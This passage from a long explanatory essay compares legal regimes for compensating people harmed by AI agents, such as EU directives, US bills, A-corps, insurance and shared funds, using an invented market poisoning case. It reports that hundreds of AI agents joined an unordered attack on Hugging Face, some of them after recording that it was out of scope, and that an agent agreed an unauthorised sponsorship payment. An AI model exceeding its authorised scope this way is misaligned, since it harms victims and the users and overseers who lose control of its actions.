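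At the market, the firm and the maker of its AI model would probably form such a unit. The second agent's operator would not be part of it, because its agent met the firm's for only one night, and it and the firm had never marketed anything together. The rule suits regular business partners, not strangers whose agents connect through an open protocol. The proposal on logs would help the visitor more, since deleting everything the next morning would count against the firm.

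### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that do depend on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a defendant had broken a duty of care, courts could also have presumed in some cases that the breach led to the AI's harmful output. The visitor might have used this presumption against Ana or the second operator, but only after proving the breach, which was the hard part.

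The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers split over bringing back AI liability rules* (2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a wider drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

The break-in at Hugging Face has revived the argument, and in a European Parliament debate in October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to cover the development and testing of AI, which largely fall outside the Product Liability Directive because a model in testing is not yet on the market. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has also said the Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents (Tech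 Policy Press' *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026)).

The AI Act lets regulators demand information from companies and fine them, but the fines do not compensate the people harmed. Kokalari makes a better point about timing, since parts of the Act are not yet in force and the Product Liability Directive is untested. Europe could reasonably wait to see how judges apply the Directive to AI agents, but waiting will do little for people who lose money to them.

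### Britain's rules for self-driving cars

Britain has statutes that move responsibility from the user of an autonomous vehicle to the companies behind it. According to Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the car from criminal liability for how it drives itself. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays the victim and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer, so an injured pedestrian does not have to work out whether a sensor, a map or a software update failed.

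Interface proposes sorting AI agents into five levels in a similar way. Users would be mostly responsible for agents that do narrow tasks under close supervision, and developers for those that decide and act almost alone. Ana typed one request and the software did the rest, so her agent would rank near the top and the firm would bear most of the responsibility.

That seems fair to Ana, but an agent is harder to classify than a car. The same software may ask for approval at every step one day and at none the next, depending on the user's settings. Firms would also have a reason to add approval requests that nobody reads, because each request would make the user look more in control.

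### Washington's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration also favours liability, but under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that nothing would make AI safer than holding its makers liable for their products (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, who used to lead AI policy at the White House, agrees that this works better than new rules. The appeal is that companies would have a financial reason to find dangers before a release, and the government would not have to decide in advance which precautions are right.

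Existing law may not make anybody liable. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, without the law holding anybody responsible. The main federal hacking law requires intent, which creates the same weakness as the knowledge requirement in California's law. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts think AI is socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence while standards of reasonable care are still forming.

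Lior is more hopeful. She told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone without examining the software. Placing a canopy over a running generator is a similar mistake. But everybody knows which car ran the light, while the firm at the market can still say that the second agent made the mistake.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward at least four proposals that would assign liability for AI systems. None has become law.

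| Proposal | Who would be liable, and for what | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and some companies that deploy AI, for harm from defective AI systems | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers that fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills | Announced by two senators in 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Developers, for harm from their AI even if they took reasonable care | Draft from October 2026 |
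| SAFE AI Act | Developers, for their models' unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft |

The AI LEAD Act is the closest to the European approach. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it to let victims bring product liability claims in federal court (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*). According to the committee's summary, the grounds would include defective design and failure to warn, and the federal and state attorneys general could also sue. Claimants would have four years from discovering the harm and its cause, and states could keep stronger protections.

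The bill would also require foreign developers to register a representative in the United States before offering an AI system there. A victim would then have someone to serve with court papers, which Ms Cameron lacked in her hit-and-run case. The requirement would not help the visitor if the second agent's operator merely used a registered developer's model.

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The libertarian magazine also quotes a provision that makes developers liable for a "failure to exercise reasonable care", which is much closer to ordinary negligence than to the European rule. For such claims, the bill would change which court hears the visitor's case more than what the visitor has to prove.

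Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, wrote the AI Agent Accountability Act to address hacking. It would help a victim like Hugging Face but do nothing about a poisoning. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act draft would help the visitor most, because careful testing would not excuse the developer. The objection is that a developer would pay for accidents it could not have prevented at a reasonable cost, and might stop selling to small customers like Ana. Supporters can answer that manufacturers of ordinary goods have operated under a similar rule for decades and mostly raised their prices a little.

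The SAFE AI Act draft would, on its face, cover the poisoning, because nobody intended it and the visitor is a third party. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, which gives opponents something to object to besides the liability rule.

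Under any of these bills, a lot depends on who counts as the developer. At the market it could be the firm, which built the agent, or the company that trained the model inside it. The model company probably has more money, but it knew nothing about the market and could not have stopped it. Lior told Axios that the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, and that those who host and deploy their models may deserve a share. The European Directive avoids this choice by letting the victim sue both the maker of the product and the maker of a defective component.

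Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Durbin is retiring from the Senate, so the AI LEAD Act will need a new lead Democrat.

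## Proposals for new liable entities, stricter liability and shared funds

The bills in Congress would all make an existing company pay. Some legal scholars think courts could manage without such laws by adjusting existing rules. Others propose creating a new kind of company for AI agents, holding more people liable without fault, or setting up a shared fund for victims.

### Looking to the humans behind the software

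In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because current AI lacks intentions of the kind humans have, courts should apply objective standards, such as reasonable care, to the people and companies that design, deploy and use it. They also argue that nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a human assistant with a program.

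This would help the visitor at Ana's market, because English law does not make anyone vicariously liable for software in the way it makes employers liable for careless employees. The principle doesn't settle whose assistant the software was, since Ana gave the order and the firm ran the agent. It also doesn't help against the second agent's operator, because the visitor has no defendant to hold to the standard of care.

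In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Maarten Herbosch would also place liability on humans. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib report in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that he thinks AI agents' limits and constant need to consult people weaken the case for treating them as legal persons. They call this description of agents dated, and events support them, since about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered. Herbosch's conclusion may hold even if the description is dated, because somebody still chose to run each agent.

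Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, argues that existing tort law can divide the blame if courts read the log to find where the work departed from what the user authorised. In one of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a sponsorship, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao considers the outreach authorised but not the sponsorship.

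When a user sets the goal and the agent chooses the steps, Yao would apply the test courts use for contractors, which is based on who controlled how the work was done. When the agent strays from the task, Yao compares it to an employee who abandons a delivery to run a personal errand, and also draws on strict product liability.

The market fits neither comparison well. Every step served Ana's request, so there was no departure, and the firm has deleted the log. Yao's proposed "reasonable agent" standard is more useful because it requires an agent to check constraints, confirm steps with the user and keep a log. A firm whose agent never showed Ana the site plan would probably not meet it.

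### The A-corp, a company run by AI agents

Arbel and colleagues think holding humans liable will not be enough. In their opening story, set in 2030, a householder accepts an offer to speed up the home internet, and a swarm of agents built on several companies' models starts the job. Three months later the FBI calls, because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection. One agent in the records gave a name that nobody will claim, and other agents no longer exist.

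They distinguish two kinds of identity that the law would need. Thin identity ties an AI's act to a responsible human. Thick identity separates AI agents from one another, so that a penalty falls on software whose goals it will frustrate. Their example of thick identity is a pair of twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If the twins don't mind which of them succeeds, the law has to punish both.

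The argument requires only that an AI adjust to costs and obstacles as it pursues a goal, not that it be conscious. Arbel and colleagues have put a simulation online in which language models change their behaviour when the legal penalties change. The simulation is modest evidence of how agents would respond to real penalties, since some of OpenAI's agents carried on with the attack on Hugging Face after recording that it was out of scope.

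Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. The owner would give an AI manager a secret digital key, which the manager could use to issue narrower permissions to sub-agents, such as permission to spend up to $100. Any act that carried the A-corp's digital certificate would be the A-corp's act. The company could not argue that a sub-agent had exceeded its powers, because the law would not recognise the sub-agent.

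A public registry would list each A-corp's owners and the public keys for checking its signatures. It could also record what each key permits, so a supplier could refuse an order above that key's limit. The supplier would not normally learn the owner's name, but investigators could.

The A-corp proposal overlaps with agent IDs, but it would also give the victim a defendant with its own assets. Arbel and colleagues expect that the law will eventually have to make A-corps compulsory, because some victims, such as pedestrians, do not choose which AI they deal with. Businesses would have to check certificates, and those that didn't might be jointly liable.

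Thick identity is supposed to emerge by itself. Whatever an AI wants to achieve, it needs money and computing power, and the A-corp owns both. A manager therefore has good reason to share full control only with AIs that have the same goals, since any other AI might spend the assets on something else. Managers who choose badly will ruin their companies. Over time, the surviving A-corps should behave like single agents with stable goals, and they should try to avoid having to pay damages, which would use up their resources.

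### A one-night A-corp

Suppose this law is in force and Ana forms an A-corp for the market, funded with the $6,000 she lets her agent spend. The message about the canopy carries the A-corp's certificate, so the visitor can name a defendant at once. The second agent must have a certificate too, and if the firm dealt with that agent without checking, it might owe the share of the agent's operator. This would leave the visitor better off than with a missing name and a deleted log.

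Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose only what they put into the company, though they would accept a stricter rule if experience showed it was needed. Ana now owes her business's debts personally. With an A-corp, the visitor could take only what remained of the $6,000, unless Ana had been careless herself or a court disregarded the company.

The argument about survival also assumes that companies last. An A-corp that Ana forms on Friday and dissolves on Sunday has no time to fail in the market, and the visitor's claim may take years. By then the manager has achieved its goal, and losing the company's assets can no longer prevent that. Even among companies that last, competition eliminates those that waste their own resources, but a company that injures strangers and is never sued may do very well.

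An owner could also form an empty A-corp for every risky job. Arbel and colleagues reply in a footnote that registration and capital would cost money. Elsewhere they argue that trading partners would avoid companies that could not cover potential damages, but the visitor was not a trading partner. They also point to "veil piercing", in which a court disregards a company and makes its owners pay. They say they will address the objection that criminals could switch identities, but the replies that follow deal with other objections.

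Veil piercing is an unreliable remedy. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), Carlton had allegedly split his taxi business among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. One of the cabs ran down a pedestrian, who sued Carlton personally. New York's highest court held that the companies' thin funding was not enough to make him liable, and that raising the minimum insurance was a job for the legislature.

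Other scholars object to giving AI any legal status, a debate that Mukherjee and Chang (2026) summarise in *Operational Agency*. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons", but the EU's advisers rejected the idea. Critics fear that developers would hide behind an electronic person, which could not go to prison and might own nothing. Registering the A-corp's owners addresses the concern about anonymity, but not the concern that the entity might own nothing.

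### Why an operator with few assets takes too little care

The economist Steven Shavell analysed the problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If a job like Ana's carries a 1 per cent chance of a $400,000 injury, the expected harm is $4,000. A $500 precaution that would remove the risk, such as sending a safety inspector, is therefore worth taking.

An operator with only $10,000 can lose no more than $10,000, however badly the visitor is hurt. It therefore expects to pay 1 per cent of $10,000, or $100, and saves money by skipping the inspector.

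| Operator's assets | What it expects to pay | Does the $500 precaution pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $100 | No |
| $50,000 | $500 | It breaks even |
| $400,000 or more | $4,000 | Yes |

The same operator will also take on jobs that should not go ahead. Without the inspector, a job that pays $1,000 leaves the operator with $900 on average but costs society $3,000 more than it brings in. With the inspector, the job would still be worth doing, at a profit of $500.

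A rich operator behaves the same way if victims rarely find it. If only one victim in ten can identify the operator, a firm with millions in the bank expects to pay $400 per job, so it skips the $500 inspector. A rich firm can also limit its liability by running each market through a separate company that holds only $10,000.

The calculation assumes that operators care only about money and know the odds, and it doesn't explain every accident. A photograph of the finished stalls would have cost a few dollars, and even the operator with $10,000 would save money by paying for one. If the firm skipped it, that is more likely because nobody thought of it.

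### Stricter liability for users, workers and developers

Krook found no clear criminal liability in most cases where AI agents hire people, and proposes holding users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. People who deliberately bypass an AI model's safeguards would commit a separate offence. Developers would face strict liability offences if they created serious risks to the public, as chemical manufacturers do in some pollution cases.

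The proposal to hold workers strictly liable is the hardest to defend. A worker should be suspicious if an agent asks her to accept a huge transfer of money, and Krook reasonably expects courts to develop a duty to make inquiries in such cases. But strict liability would punish even a worker who made every sensible inquiry. Few hired workers could pay much, so the rule would lead to convictions but little compensation.

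Krook suggests adapting Britain's Animals Act 1971 to treat the user as the "keeper" of a dangerous agent, but worries that a user might not know the agent was dangerous. Under the Act, the keeper's knowledge matters for ordinary animals such as dogs, but the keeper of a dangerous species such as a tiger is liable regardless. Legislators would therefore have to decide which rule should apply to AI agents, and whether the keeper at the market was Ana or the firm, which alone could see and stop the agent.

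His proposal for companies is more promising. It draws on the Australian idea of "systems intentionality", which treats a company's systems and policies as evidence of its state of mind. In *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), Australia's High Court applied similar reasoning to a college that had removed checks on enrolments, leaving students with debts for courses many of them never really took. In the counterfeit handbag case, a prosecutor could argue that the firm built a service in which no human saw what its suppliers wrote. The firm could then no longer rely on its senior managers' ignorance of the order.

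Krook acknowledges some of the difficulties. An offence of bypassing safeguards could also cover researchers who bypass them to find flaws. Developers have not managed to stop people bypassing safeguards despite years of work. Strict liability might push developers to try harder, or it might punish them for a problem nobody knows how to solve.

### Treating the group as one enterprise

In *Machines Without Principals* (2014), David Vladeck, a former head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), considered driverless car crashes that nobody can explain. He proposed making the companies that built the car and its parts jointly liable as a "common enterprise", so that the victim would not have to work out which of them was at fault. Courts already use the idea in FTC cases against related companies that run a scam through shared offices, managers and bank accounts.

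The firm and the supplier of its AI model would probably qualify, but the second agent's operator would not, as with the "commercial and technological unit" that the EU's expert group proposed. A court could relax the test to ask only whether people were pursuing a common aim, but then each hired worker might owe $400,000 for helping to set up a market.

Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner think one rule cannot cover all these situations, so *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) proposes one for each of three risks. If software acts independently for somebody, that person would be liable for it as they would be for a human assistant. If people and software work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions, the companies behind the collaboration would each pay a share based on how much they benefited from it and controlled it. If many systems interact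 and nobody can isolate any one of them, a fund paid for by the industry would compensate the victim.

This scheme describes the market better than the others because the market contains all three of its categories: the firm's agent acted for Ana, worked through people, and exchanged messages with a stranger's agent. But each side would argue for the category that suited it. The firm would blame the interaction between agents so that the fund would pay, while the fund's lawyers would blame the firm's agent alone. The visitor would not have to prove who caused the poisoning, but would have to argue about which kind of accident it was, still without the missing log.

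### Using the software as evidence about people

Mukherjee and Chang propose using the way an AI system works as evidence about the people responsible for it, an approach they call "operational agency". This would create no new defendant or duty. The goals the system was built to pursue help to show what those people intended, its ability to predict outcomes helps to show what they should have foreseen, and its safeguards help to show how careful they were. A diagram links the people, companies and AI agents involved, and the court decides how much weight to give each link.

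In their invented example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent starts sub-agents that copy protected material. Suppose the developer rewarded the agent mainly for speed, saw copying in its own tests and installed only a weak filter. The link from the developer would then count heavily, and the link from an innocent user lightly. A user who got around strong safeguards could instead bear most of the blame.

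This method suits short-lived networks in one respect, because the firm's design documents, test reports and code should still exist after it has deleted the night's messages. The surviving records could show that the service never compared the positions of two pieces of equipment, or that engineers considered letting users see the site plan and decided against it.

But design records cannot show whether the firm's agent or the second agent chose the generator's position. Mukherjee and Chang say that a claimant must still prove causation and damages separately. They would also treat a model's training data as evidence of what its developer should have known. A model trained on much of the internet has processed warnings about generators in enclosed spaces, but also about almost everything else. If that were enough, almost every accident would be foreseeable. The three tests also do not produce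 a number, and experts who review agents' logs often disagree about where the mistake was.

### Compulsory insurance

For the operator that has only $10,000, an insurance policy covering the whole loss would cost at least $4,000 without an inspector. The operator would never buy it voluntarily, because it expects to lose only $100 without insurance. If the law required the policy, and the insurer charged much less to operators who used an inspector, the operator would pay the $500 for one.

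This works only if the insurer can tell who takes precautions. If it charges everyone $4,000, an insured operator gains nothing by hiring an inspector. According to Mukherjee and Chang, insurers struggle to price AI risks because the systems are opaque and unpredictable. They hope that evidence about goals, predictions and safeguards will help, as security requirements did for insurance against hacking. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so Ana's ordinary business insurance might not cover the poisoning.

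The amount of insurance matters as much as the requirement to carry it. A $10,000 policy like those on Carlton's cabs would pay a fortieth of the visitor's loss. Mukherjee and Chang describe a 2021 proposal by Alicia Lai that would make an advanced AI system a legal person that must carry insurance, with its creators liable only for egregious conduct. That could be better for victims than an A-corp with no assets, but if the policy were too small, the creators' protection would leave victims to bear the rest of the loss.

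Hobbyists and anonymous operators would probably ignore the insurance requirement. Police can identify a car by its number plate and stop it, but the second agent only had to send a message. Agents' business partners would have to ask for proof of insurance, just as they would have to check an A-corp's certificate.

### Shared funds

A fund can pay victims even if nobody finds the operator. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau, which protected Ms Cameron after the hit-and-run, gets its money from motor insurers, who pass the cost on to drivers. A similar fund for AI agents could charge a levy on each job. If one job in 10,000 caused a $400,000 injury and left nobody to pay, the levy would have to be $40 a job, plus the cost of running the fund.

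A flat levy gives operators no reason to be careful, because careless operators pay the same as careful ones. The fund could reduce this problem by charging more to firms with bad records and by suing any operator identified later. The American nuclear power industry has a shared scheme that creates a stronger incentive. Each reactor's owner buys private insurance, and if the cost of an accident exceeds that cover, all the owners must contribute. This gives them a reason to care about one another's safety, but it depends on having a small number of reactors that the regulator can easily find.

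A fund for AI accidents also needs a definition of an AI accident. The visitor would qualify because software chose the positions, but somebody poisoned at a market arranged by careless humans would not. A government could avoid this distinction by covering accidental injuries whatever their cause, as New Zealand has since 1974. Its scheme covers inhaling a gas on a specific occasion, so it would pay for the visitor's treatment and normally 80 per cent of lost earnings, regardless of who placed the generator. In exchange, injured people generally cannot sue for compensation.

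This approach solves the visitor's problem better than any rule about agents, but it removes most of the financial pressure that a lawsuit would put on the firm, so regulators or prosecutors would have to apply that pressure instead. It also covers only injuries, so it would not help the owner of the copied handbag brand.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Who pays the visitor | What the visitor must prove | If nobody finds the second agent's operator |
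|---|---|---|---|
| Objective standards for humans | Anyone who designed, ran or used the software carelessly | Carelessness and causation | Other careless parties pay, if liability is joint |
| A-corp | The A-corp, up to its assets | A wrongful act under its certificate, and causation | A business that failed to check the certificate might pay |
| Strict liability for users and workers | Mainly Ana and the workers, if a court orders compensation as well as a fine | Nothing, because a prosecutor brings the case | Prosecutors turn to the people they can find |
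| Common enterprise | The firm and its regular suppliers, jointly | An accident that points to a defect, and close links between the companies | The known companies pay, but only if the agent that failed was theirs |
| Separate regimes | The firm or Ana, several companies in shares, or a fund | Which regime applies | The fund pays, if interacting systems caused the harm |
| Operational agency | People whose design or use of the software shows fault | Fault, causation and damages | It offers no design records for that operator |
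| Compulsory insurance | The liable person's insurer | Whatever the ordinary liability rule requires | No policy pays for that operator |
| Shared fund | Everybody who pays the levy | An injury that the fund covers | The fund pays |

Several of these proposals could work together. If operators had to carry $1 million of insurance and there was a shared fund as a backup, the visitor would claim from the firm's insurer if the firm was liable and from the fund if it was not. The fund could then pursue the missing operator for having no insurance, which is much easier to prove than carelessness in placing a generator.

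Insurers normally refuse to cover deliberate crime, and a fund for injuries would not compensate a company, so the owner of the counterfeited handbag brand would still have to rely on the liability of Ana's business. If Ana could run the stalls through a one-night A-corp, the brand's owner might recover only whatever was left of $6,000.
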